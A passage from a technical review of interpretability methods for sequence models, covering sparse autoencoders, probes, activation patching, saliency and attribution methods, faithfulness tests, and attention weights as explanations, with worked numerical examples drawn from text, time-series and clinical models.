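Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually by maximum activation again. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model read the passages that most strongly activated a feature, wrote a short description, and used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other passages. This improves on naming a neuron from ten sentences, since a wrong description should predict badly. But if the other passages come from the same corpus, a description that holds only for that corpus would still predict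 well, which is the error Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

By 2025 researchers had begun to doubt that these features are the network's true parts. *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025), cited in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), states the objection in its title. *Glyph* describes a related problem called feature splitting, in which autoencoders that keep the top *K* values tend to learn only narrow features and miss broader clinical concepts. Its remedy is to train the first few features to rebuild the activations by themselves, then a larger group, and so on, so that the early features have to be general. This helps the method find broader concepts, but it also means the designer's choices partly determine which "parts" it finds.

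### Information a layer holds and information the model uses

A probe tests whether a layer contains specific information more directly than naming the layer's features does. It is a simple model trained to predict a known property from the layer's activations. For a property *z* and activations *h*, a linear probe computes *ẑ* = *w*·*h* + *b*, with *w* and *b* learned from the training data. If the estimates are accurate on new data, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it, as Lyu and colleagues warned for text models.

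Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, measured this gap in nine time series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many kinds of series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. They generated artificial series from known rules, such as a straight trend or an oscillation, so they knew the exact slope or frequency behind each one. Their main comparison paired seven rules with the nine models. In 42 of the 63 combinations, linear probes recovered such properties more than 95 per cent as well as a reference estimator that was given the rule and details such as the noise level.

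They then tested whether the forecasts reflected the same property. They made pairs of series that shared the same random noise and differed only in, say, slope. The difference between the two true futures is the change that a good forecast should show. After subtracting the average from each change, they computed

*u* = ⟨forecast change, true change⟩ / ‖true change‖²

where the top of the fraction multiplies the two changes hour by hour and adds up the products. If the true change over four hours is −3, −1, 1, 3 and the forecast changes by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, then *u* = 10/20 = 0.5, so the forecast moved the right way by half the right amount. A negative *u* means that the forecast moved the wrong way.

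The median response over the 63 combinations, scaled by the response of an ideal forecaster, was only 0.46. Of the 42 combinations with highly readable properties, 20 had responses below 0.5, and five of those were negative. For the straight trend, a probe could read the slope almost perfectly in eight of the nine models, yet in three of those eight a steeper past moved the forecast in the wrong direction. A researcher who had only trained probes would have concluded that these models handled trends correctly.

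The probe results also need a control, which here is a linear probe on the raw input. For the straight trend, the control did about as well as a linear probe on the hidden layers, so the latter's success shows only that the network had kept the slope. For damped oscillations, the control did no better than chance while the probe on the hidden layers did well, so the network's processing had made the property readable by a linear probe. Neither result shows whether the forecast depends on the property.

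The gap also appeared in real data. When Yang and colleagues added trends and waves to data from the ETTh1 benchmark, probes stayed accurate but the median response to an added trend was −0.50. A strong trend produced responses of 0.89 on electricity data and 0.71 on weather data, so the size and even the sign of the response depend on the series.

### Changing activations to test their use

*PatchLens* (2026) divides techniques for examining a network's internals into two kinds. Observational techniques, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, read the network's state to show what it represents. Interventional techniques change an activation to show what the network uses. The standard intervention is activation patching, described in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots.

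Take two inputs that differ in a chosen way, such as "The soup was good, not bad" (the clean input) and "The soup was bad, not good" (the corrupted one). Run the model on both and store the activations. Then run it again on the corrupted sentence, but at one layer and position put the stored clean activation in place of the corrupted one. If *M* is the model's score for a positive review, the effect of the patch is

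*M*(corrupted run with the clean activation) − *M*(corrupted run)

Suppose the model's score is 0.1 on the corrupted sentence and 0.7 after patching. The effect is 0.6, which means the activation carries information that the rest of the network uses to tell the reviews apart. Each layer and position requires a separate run, so a full map of a large model takes a lot of compute.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports that patching has been used to find where language models store facts and which activations represent the truth of a statement. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to models that read computer code, cites work by Zhang and Nanda in which the results varied substantially with the measure of success and the way of patching. The results also depend on the pair of inputs. The two soup reviews can reveal where the model handles word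 order, but not where it recognizes that the text is about food, because both reviews are about food.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied both patching and probes to a network that counts objects in images, and concluded that each method can succeed where the other fails. In one test, the researchers copied the activation of an extra object from a two-object image into a run on a one-object image. The count changed from 1 to 2, but only when they patched an early layer. Images are not sequences, but the network was a transformer, so the conclusion probably applies to sequence models too.

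An effective intervention does not establish that the model naturally uses the direction being edited, a limit that Yang and colleagues state explicitly. In forecasting models, they computed the change to a hidden layer that should produce the correct forecast response, then applied it. This worked in all 63 combinations, with a median response of 1.00. But when they changed the slope or frequency in the input instead, the hidden layer moved in a direction almost unrelated to the computed change, and 99.6 per cent of that movement (measured as squared length) had no immediate effect on the forecast. The models could produce the right response but usually did not. Patching is somewhat safer in this respect because it inserts an activation the model really produced, though for a different input.

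One can therefore make three separate claims about a layer: that it contains some information, that changing it can alter the output, and that the model relies on the information in normal use. PatchLens's division into "represents" and "uses" merges the last two. Patching also goes beyond Shickel and Rashidi's definition of network analysis, because it shows how a component affects the output as well as what the component responds to. Attribution graphs go further by tracing such effects from feature to feature for a single input.

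### Sparse autoencoders on time series and health records

Work on these data is recent, and it is not yet clear that every time series model has the problem sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* trained them on a forecasting transformer, with dictionaries half, equal to and four times the size of the layer. The researchers concluded that this model, at least, did not need superposition, the crowding of concepts that motivates the method in language models.

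Naming the features is also harder than for text, because the inputs that activate a feature most strongly are stretches of signal rather than sentences. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) trained autoencoders on Chronos, a time series foundation model, using about 100,000 time series segments and 64 active features at a time. An automatic procedure could label only 17.2 per cent of the features. The study also switched off increasingly large groups of features and measured the effect on forecasts, the kind of intervention needed to support a claim that the model uses those features.

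*TimeSAE* (2026) instead applies the autoencoder to the input series, with a dictionary scaled to the number of variables times the number of time steps. For the intensive-care record this product is 18, so a dictionary four times as large would have 72 features. The method suits models whose internals are hidden, but it fits network analysis only loosely because its features are patterns in the data rather than parts of the model.

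*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examined a transformer trained on electronic health records. In the first layer, 45.7 per cent of the features responded to a single kind of entry in the record. In layer 6, only 0.5 per cent did, and a typical feature responded to about 30 kinds of entry from several clinical categories. The network may therefore be moving from individual entries to broader concepts.

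The researchers also compared the features with the layer's ordinary activations for predicting death. The features did better when the predictor used the whole record. But a full record can contain entries that reveal the outcome, and when the researchers restricted the input to prevent this, the ordinary activations did as well or better in every setting. The AUC was 0.871 for the features and 0.880 for the activations on one intensive-care database, and 0.836 and 0.914 on another. Splitting the layer into features therefore did not improve prediction in the conditions that matter to a hospital, and on the second database it lost a good deal of useful information. A hospital might accept slightly worse predictions in exchange for features that doctors can check, but only if those features are stable.

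The features were not very stable. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, only 21 per cent of the features reappeared, and they advise treating individual features as illustrations. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyse electrocardiograms, includes the same check in its standard tests, comparing how well features match between training runs with how well they would match by chance. It also compares models only at equal dictionary sizes, because choosing a size separately for each model could make that model look better than it is. Without such checks, a doctor who reads that a feature stands for "worsening kidney function" cannot tell whether it describes the risk model or one training run of the autoencoder.

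## Sequential saliency: which positions in the sequence mattered

Sequential saliency concerns one prediction from one input, whereas network analysis describes what a unit does over many inputs. For an input with *T* positions and an output *S*, such as the 70 per cent risk, a method returns *T* scores, one for each hour, word or visit. The nine subgroups that Shickel and Rashidi list calculate these scores differently, and two methods can give the same word scores with opposite signs even when both are calculated correctly.

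### Class activation maps

One kind of convolutional network provides scores for each time step almost for free. Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, used networks with global average pooling, in which each class score is a weighted sum of the filters' averages. A class activation map (CAM) applies the same weights before the averaging:

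CAM<sub>c</sub>(*t*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> *A*<sub>k</sub>(*t*)

Here *A*<sub>k</sub>(*t*) is the response of filter *k* at time *t*, and *w*<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> is that filter's weight for class *c*. Suppose the last layer has two filters, with weights of 1 and −0.5 for the class "dies in hospital".

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
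| Filter 1 (weight 1) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Filter 2 (weight −0.5) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Class activation map | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.375 |

The network computes the class score from the averages as 1.25 − 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.375, which is also the average of the map. Apart from any constant the network adds, the map therefore divides the score exactly among the four hours. Hours 2 and 3 supported the prediction, and hour 4 counted against it.

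The division is exact only for positions in the last layer. Each response in that layer depends on a window of the input, and after several layers the window can cover most of the record, so the score at hour 3 may be due to readings at hour 1. The map also has only one score per time step, regardless of the number of variables. In *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024), which used CAM on recordings of rehabilitation exercises, each score covers the patient's whole pose at that moment and does not separate the arm from the knee. The study also notes that the map uses the weights of the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, the map shows the evidence for the wrong answer, which is useful for finding the error but confusing to a reader who expects evidence for the right one.

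### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods work on any differentiable network, whereas CAM needs a particular last layer. The simplest gradient method scores each position by ∂*S*/∂*x*<sub>t</sub>, the rate at which the output would change if that input changed slightly. This score measures sensitivity, which is different from how much the input contributed to the output.

Let *x*<sub>t</sub> be the heart rate at hour *t* minus the patient's normal rate, and suppose the model's score is *S* = 0.02*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.01*x*<sub>6</sub>. The heart rate was normal at hour 1 and 30 beats too high at hour 6, so *S* = 0.30. The gradient is 0.02 for hour 1 and 0.01 for hour 6, so hour 1 looks twice as important even though the whole score came from hour 6. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the correct contributions, 0 and 0.30. Shickel and Rashidi include this multiplication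 in their account of gradient saliency, but the gradient alone measures how sensitive the score is to each hour's heart rate, not how much that hour contributed, so the two versions can rank the hours in opposite orders.

Gradient times input fails when the output levels off. Suppose the score rises by 0.03 for each beat per minute above a normal heart rate, up to 20 beats, and then stays at 0.6. At 30 beats above normal, the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is zero, even though a normal heart rate would have reduced the score by 0.6.

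Integrated gradients solve this by measuring the gradient at many points between a neutral input *x*′, called the baseline, and the real one:

IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*<sub>i</sub> dα

With a normal heart rate as the baseline, the gradient is 0.03 for the first two-thirds of the path and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is therefore 0.02, and the score is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with this property trivially pass a test of it. Completeness is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gave the whole total to hour 1 would be complete.

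The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline were 20 beats above normal, the heart rate in this example would score zero, because the model's output is the same at 20 and at 30.

Choosing a baseline is harder for text, where no word means "nothing". *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) follows the common practice of using the embedding of the padding token, a filler that makes texts the same length. It then sums the scores over the numbers in each word's embedding. But a point halfway between the embeddings of the padding token and "good" is not the embedding of any word, so the method averages gradients over inputs that never occurred in training. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) attributes poor results on large language models to this. In its example, the decisive word was "Columbia", but integrating along the path moved most of the score to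 the first few tokens.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found less difference between methods. It used the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients to identify the essential steps in a model's written reasoning, and all three gave similar results. Integrated gradients selected slightly smaller sets of steps but took much more computation. The paper used the average of all the tokens in the reasoning as the baseline for integrated gradients, and it scored steps instead of single words. Either choice might explain why the methods differed less.

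### Erasure, occlusion and LIME

Erasure measures contribution by removing a position and running the model again. The score of position *t* is *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* without *t*). In the version Shickel and Rashidi describe, Li and colleagues (2016) compute the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label and average it over a collection of texts. The average is a global explanation because it shows how much a word or an internal value matters in general. Without the averaging, the score explains a single prediction. Li and colleagues also searched for the fewest words whose removal would change the model's decision.

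Occlusion replaces part of a sequence instead of deleting it, then measures how the prediction changes. Sequence models often require a replacement because the remaining steps have to keep their places. DeepBind, for example, mutated letters in a DNA sequence and compared the predictions.

The choice of replacement matters a great deal for measurements. A heart rate of zero means cardiac arrest, so replacing hour 5 with zeros adds alarming information instead of removing it. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) used seven replacements. Three changed single time points to zero, to their inverse or to the mean of the series. The other four changed an interval around each point, one of them by reordering the values in it. Intervals make more sense for the intensive-care record, where hours 4 and 6 would otherwise reveal most of what hour 5 contained.

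Erasure needs one run of the model for each position, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Gradients give an estimate with less. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), which scores tokens for a model that grades reasoning, multiplies the gradient by the difference between a token's embedding and that of a meaningless token. This takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the text's length. The estimate is good if the output changes in a nearly straight line between the two embeddings. In the heart-rate example, the gradient estimate would be zero, while erasure would give the correct 0.6.

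LIME removes many random combinations of words, instead of one word at a time, and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs. Each word's score is its weight in that sum. The score reflects the word's effect in various contexts, but each word still gets only one number.

### Why "not bad" needs a score of its own

Consider a shorter review, "The soup was not bad", and suppose that a model gives these scores for how positive it is:

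| Words kept after "The soup was" | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| not | −0.1 |
| bad | −0.8 |
| not bad | 0.6 |

Erasing "not" lowers the score from 0.6 to −0.8, so "not" contributes 1.4. Erasing "bad" lowers it from 0.6 to −0.1, so "bad" contributes 0.7. These contributions add up to 2.1, far more than the original score of 0.6, and they make "bad" look like a strongly positive word. A LIME-style weighted sum, fitted with equal weight on each of the four rows, gives "not" 0.65 and "bad" −0.05, although "bad" by itself scores −0.8.

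All three numbers for "bad" correctly describe the model, but none of them shows that the positive score comes from the two words together. Their combined effect is 0.6 − (−0.1) − (−0.8) = 1.5, which no weighted sum of separate words can represent. The fitted sum predicts 0.225 for "not bad" instead of 0.6.

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues (2018) developed for LSTMs, scores a phrase as a unit. At each step it splits the network's state into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else, *h*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub>, and carries both parts through to the output. The score for "not bad" is the part of the output that comes from β. Because the network's gates multiply their inputs and apply nonlinear functions to them, the method needs a rule for dividing the result between the two parts, and the scores depend on that rule. According to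 Shickel and Rashidi, the method gave more sensible explanations than other methods for a few selected examples and separated positive phrases from negative ones more clearly, findings that both concern plausibility.

Someone also has to choose which phrase to score. A five-word sentence has 15 runs of consecutive words and a 20-word sentence has 210, so scoring every run soon produces more results than anyone will read.

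Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show the same difficulty in current language models. In a long, negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive", several methods mostly marked "positive" or words near it, while Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, marked the whole phrase. The researchers chose this example themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often Grad-ELLM succeeds.

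### Learned masks and rationales

Instead of scoring every word, a second network can learn to select the ones that matter. Lei and colleagues (2016) trained a generator that gives each word a value *z*<sub>t</sub> of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), together with a predictor that reads only the words kept. The selection, called a rationale, serves as the explanation. To keep it short and continuous, training adds a penalty of the form

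λ<sub>1</sub> Σ *z*<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ |*z*<sub>t</sub> − *z*<sub>t−1</sub>|

The first sum counts the words kept, and the second counts the switches between keeping and dropping. Keeping "not bad" from the short review gives a penalty of 2λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>, while keeping "soup" and "bad" gives 2λ<sub>1</sub> + 3λ<sub>2</sub>. The penalty therefore favours phrases over scattered words, which helps keep negations such as "not bad" together.

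A rationale shows which words the predictor used, since the predictor receives no others, but it doesn't explain why the generator selected them. The generator receives the full text and could learn to select a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. The predictor could then infer the label from the punctuation. The rationale would look faithful, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with the reasons for the decision, as in the system Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

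Goh and colleagues started with a trained network that predicted chemical properties from a formula. They then trained a mask to hide as much of the formula as possible without changing the network's output. The parts left visible matched known chemistry, which again supports the explanation's plausibility more than its faithfulness.

Two further subgroups in the review, causality and timestep decay, contain one study each. The third, attention, is much larger and has its own problems.

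### Testing saliency by deletion

If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-ranked positions should change the output quickly. Researchers measure this in two complementary ways. For a set *r* of top-ranked positions,

comprehensiveness = *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *S*(*x*) − *S*(*r* alone)

Suppose a method ranks hours 5 and 6 highest. The predicted risk is 0.70 with all hours included, 0.25 without those two, and 0.62 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, so the two hours were needed, and sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08, so they were nearly enough alone. Under these definitions, a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses the same names but treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as good, so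 readers have to check the definitions before comparing scores across papers.

A deletion curve avoids having to choose the size of *r*. It plots the output as positions are removed in order of their scores. The area under the curve is small if the output falls early. The measure called RISE in studies of language models is an area of this kind, and lower is better.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues, 2019), an early comparison for time series, applied the idea to saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and two methods from the multivariate group (LRP and DeepLIFT). For each series, the researchers changed the time points whose relevance exceeded a threshold and measured how much worse the classifier did. They set points to zero or to their inverse, but since a zero might itself look like an anomaly, they also introduced two tests that use the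 order of the series. On some series very few points passed the threshold, so the test changed almost nothing. A small fall in accuracy may then reflect the threshold more than the quality of the explanation.

### Inputs the model never saw

The main objection to deletion tests is that they create unnatural inputs. "The soup was" with the next word deleted, or a patient record with two hours of heart rate readings removed, may be unlike anything in the training data. If the output changes, the deleted part may have mattered, or the model may behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Erasure and LIME are open to the same objection because they also delete parts of the input, and a deletion test may favour them for that reason.

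One response is to retrain the model, which means deleting the top-ranked positions from every training example, training a new model on what remains and measuring its accuracy. The new model was trained on inputs with these gaps, so a fall in accuracy must come from lost information. But this tests a different model from the one being explained. If the old model relied on hour 5, the new one can learn to use hours 4 and 6 instead and do just as well, and the test would wrongly count the explanation as bad. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since each method and each amount of deletion needs its own model. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) states that retraining tests left its ranking of methods unchanged but omits the figures for brevity.

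A milder response is to damage the input less abruptly. Zhao and Shan's soft tests keep each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score, set it to zero otherwise, and average the results over many random draws. Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in these tests. A method that gives generally high scores keeps more words, so the model's output stays closer to the original however good the ranking is. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients only 18. On the original sufficiency measure, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients 0.089. Of the eight sets of scores in that comparison, only Grad-ELLM's beat the random ones.

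Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0 average 0.275. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.4. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan tested eight methods and random scores on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. They used 19 values of π and 15 random draws for each.

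After the correction, all eight methods beat random scores on average sufficiency for both models. They did much worse on comprehensiveness, where random scores matched or beat three of the eight methods on each model. The methods generally had an advantage only when the test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. They concede that an input with some embeddings set to zero is still not natural text.

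*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes changing the model rather than the test. It calls an attribution faithful only if the scores predict the effect of removing words and the model was trained on inputs with words removed. Ordinary gradients fail this standard because they describe the effect of tiny changes rather than removals, and ordinary erasure fails because the model never learned to handle missing words. Training on such inputs addresses the objection to erasure well, but it doesn't help a hospital that has already bought a model trained without them.

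### When the output is a generated text

A classifier produces one number to explain, but a language model may write several pages. One has to decide what counts as *S*. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the written response fixed and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

*F*(*x*; *y*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><t</sub>)

where *x* is the prompt and *y*<sub><t</sub> is the part of the response before token *t*. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and hiding a passage of the prompt changes only the second, to 0.1. Then *F* falls by log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6. Tokens that the model could predict without the passage drop out of the difference.

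A response can contain several claims that depend on different passages, and a score for the whole response can combine them. *ContextCite* (2024) therefore splits the response into sentences and explains each one separately. As *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the method, it is close to LIME: it removes random sets of passages from the prompt, records how the probability of the response changes, and fits a weighted sum that gives most passages a weight of zero.

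If the model's probabilities are hidden, researchers can compare the texts it writes before and after a deletion. *Sentence-Level Attribution* did this for biographies and found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect, because a model can often write a plausible biography from memory. A small effect therefore does not show that the model did not use the sentences when it had them.

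When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the last lines of that reasoning receive most of the score because the answer follows directly from them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this with AttnLRP, a relevance-propagation method, on questions whose answers were scattered through a long text. The reasoning received about 80 per cent of the score when it was short and over 90 per cent when it was long. The highest-scoring tenth of the prompt's tokens contained 26 per cent of the relevant tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10 per cent when it reasoned first. The scores may well be faithful to the last step of the computation, but users cannot tell from them which part of the prompt led to the answer.

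FlashTrace explains the answer first and then the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first pass. Suppose the first pass gives 10 per cent of the score to the prompt and 90 per cent to the reasoning. If the second pass traces 40 per cent of the reasoning's score to the prompt, the prompt's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46, or 46 per cent.

The time needed to explain long outputs was also a practical obstacle. Most methods explain one token at a time, so the work grows with the length of the context multiplied by the length of the output. Pan and colleagues say that integrated gradients can take over ten hours for a response of 5,000 tokens. The fastest earlier method they timed took more than 38 minutes, and FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds because it treats the whole response as one target. This loses some accuracy. On a set of multi-step questions, tracing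 every token separately took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace, but its RISE score was slightly better (0.116 against 0.128, where lower is better).

*DeltaTrace* replaces gradients with the slope between two complete runs, one with the real prompt and one with the chosen tokens masked. In the earlier heart-rate example, this slope is 0.6/30 = 0.02, which gives the correct contribution without any points in between. The masked prompt is still an unnatural input. On 16 examples, the method took about as long in total as FlashTrace (11.4 seconds against 12.2) and used somewhat less memory.

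Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, using the model Qwen3-8B. *DeltaTrace* had the lowest RISE on ten tasks, and its largest gain over FlashTrace was on mathematics problems, 0.232 against 0.349. The ranking of FlashTrace and AttnLRP differed between studies on tasks where the model had to follow a value through a chain of variable assignments. Pan and colleagues had reported that FlashTrace found 51 to 76 per cent of the relevant tokens and AttnLRP no more than 23 per cent. Liang and colleagues reported averages of 79 per cent for AttnLRP and 77 per cent for FlashTrace, but they ranked only the tokens in the body of the passage and allowed larger selections for the two longest chains. FlashTrace's advantage in the earlier study therefore seems to have depended heavily on how the researchers counted.

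Neither ranking suggests that the problem is solved. When a question asked for eight facts hidden in a long text, the tenth of the tokens that *DeltaTrace* ranked highest contained 13.6 per cent of the evidence. For the other six methods, the figure was between 0.5 and 7.7 per cent. A random tenth of the tokens would contain about 10 per cent.

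## Attention weights: one mechanism in two groups

Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks to improve translation, and only later used it as an explanation. Because the earliest words may have little effect on the last hidden state, Bahdanau and colleagues let the network draw on the hidden state of every word, with a weight on each. In the version that Shickel and Rashidi describe, the network compares each hidden state *h*<sub>t</sub> with a learned list of numbers *w*, converts the results into attention weights α<sub>t</sub>, and adds up the weighted states:

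α<sub>t</sub> = exp(*w*·*h*<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(*w*·*h*<sub>i</sub>),  *c* = Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub> *h*<sub>t</sub>

The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. The network computes its output from *c*, the context vector. Suppose a network applies attention to hours 4 to 6 of the intensive-care record, and its last layer computes a risk score as a weighted sum of the entries of *c*.

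| | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison *w*·*h*<sub>t</sub> | 0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | |
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Risk score of the hidden state alone | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Weight × risk score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The weight for hour 6, for example, is exp(1.8) / (exp(0) + exp(1.1) + exp(1.8)) = 6.05 / 10.05, or about 0.6.

The second row looks like a ready-made saliency map. It has one positive number for each position, comes from inside the model, and takes no extra computation. In 2016, Li and colleagues wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and De-Arteaga and colleagues later used attention on words such as "she" to check occupation classifiers for gender bias. Medical researchers used attention to show which hospital visits mattered.

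Attention counts as sequential saliency when it assigns one weight to each position, and as multivariate attribution when it also assigns weights to variables. Shickel and Rashidi don't apply this rule strictly. They list Sha and Wang's model of hospital mortality under sequential saliency, although it weights both the visits and the codes within each visit.

### RETAIN: the contribution of one code at one visit

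*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) is the clearest example of a model with two sets of attention weights. This heart-failure model processes a patient's history in four steps.

1. It gives each visit *j* an embedding *v*<sub>j</sub>, which is the sum of the embeddings of the codes recorded at that visit.
2. One recurrent network reads the visits backwards from the most recent and produces a visit weight α<sub>j</sub>, using the exponential formula above.
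3. Another recurrent network also reads them backwards and produces a list of numbers β<sub>j</sub>, each between −1 and 1, with one number for each coordinate of the embedding.
4. The model computes *c* = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> (β<sub>j</sub> ⊙ *v*<sub>j</sub>), where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and converts *u*·*c* + *b* into a probability, with *u* and *b* learned.

Choi and colleagues call β the variable-level attention, but its numbers belong to coordinates of the embedding, which have no names, and not to medical codes. To get a score for code *k* at visit *j*, they have to combine everything that the code passes through on its way to the output:

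ω<sub>j,k</sub> = α<sub>j</sub> *u*·(β<sub>j</sub> ⊙ *e*<sub>k</sub>) *x*<sub>j,k</sub>

Here *e*<sub>k</sub> is the embedding of the code, and *x*<sub>j,k</sub> is 1 if the visit includes it and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier history, the February 2013 visit included shortness of breath and swelling. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, α is 0.6, β is (0.5, −0.5) and *u* is (2, 1). Shortness of breath, with the embedding (1, 0.4), contributes 0.6 × (2 × 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.48. Swelling, with the embedding (0.4, 0.2), contributes 0.18. A drug with the embedding (0.1, 0.8) at the same visit would contribute −0.18.

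All three codes share the same α and β, so neither can be the score of a code. The differences between their contributions come from the embeddings and the output weights. A contribution can be negative, as the drug's is, but an attention weight α cannot. Choi and colleagues identify influential visits by their α, but by their formula a visit with a large α contributes little if its codes' contributions cancel out.

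The contributions and the constant *b* add up exactly to the log-odds of heart failure (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement), because each visit's embedding contains only that visit's codes. However, the calculation holds α and β fixed, although both depend on the whole history. Choi and colleagues chose one patient and reversed the order of the visits, which reduced the predicted risk from 24.7 to 9.0 per cent. The visit embeddings did not change, so the whole drop came from changes in α and β.

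When they instead added two heart-rhythm drugs to the record, the risk fell to 21.7 per cent. The drugs had negative contributions and also reduced the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit. A doctor who looked only at the drugs' contributions would therefore miss part of their effect.

RETAIN was about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network. Both had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression on counts of codes. A version with visit weights but no β reached 0.872, so β is there for explanation rather than accuracy. Choi and colleagues showed that the same patient's early skin complaints contributed little to the prediction and the later heart conditions contributed a lot. This example supports the plausibility of the explanations but doesn't test their faithfulness.

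Two other models in the multivariate group relate attention to individual variables in different ways. According to Shickel and Rashidi, Qin and colleagues' model (DA-RNN) forecasts financial series with one attention mechanism over variables and another over time steps. Shickel and colleagues' DeepSOFA predicts death in intensive care from vital signs, using a GRU with self-attention, and maps the attention scores back to each variable at each time step. Both models apply attention to recurrent hidden states, which already combine several variables and earlier time steps. Unlike RETAIN's formula, their weights therefore do not divide the output exactly among the readings.

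### What "high attention, therefore important" assumes

The step from "hour 6 has the largest attention weight" to "hour 6 mattered most" depends on four premises:

- The output depends on the sequence only through the weighted sum.
- A position with a larger weight contributes more to that sum.
- The hidden state at a position represents the input at that position.
- Different weights would have led to a different output.

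The premise about the weighted sum holds for a recurrent network with one attention layer on top, but not for transformers, which have many attention layers and connections that bypass them. The premise that larger weights mean larger contributions already fails in the table above, where hour 6 has twice the weight of hour 5 but contributes half as much.

The premise about hidden states is doubtful for any recurrent network, because the hidden state at hour 6 also summarizes all the hours before it. In "The soup was good, not bad", the hidden state at "bad" also contains information about "not". A high weight on "bad" could therefore mean that the network used the negation, the word itself or both.

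### Testing the premises on text

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) were the first to test the assumption systematically. They trained LSTMs that read text in both directions, with attention on top, to classify texts, answer questions and compare pairs of sentences. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by the effect of leaving the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 0.4 means two rankings put 70 per cent of the pairs in the same order.

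Average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, and agreement between attention and the leave-one-out ranking ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On two tasks that used hospital discharge summaries, detecting diabetes and telling acute from chronic anaemia, agreement with gradients was 0.38 to 0.47, which is among the best results but still weak. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Low agreement alone does not establish that attention is the inaccurate measure, and Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not sufficient explanations either.

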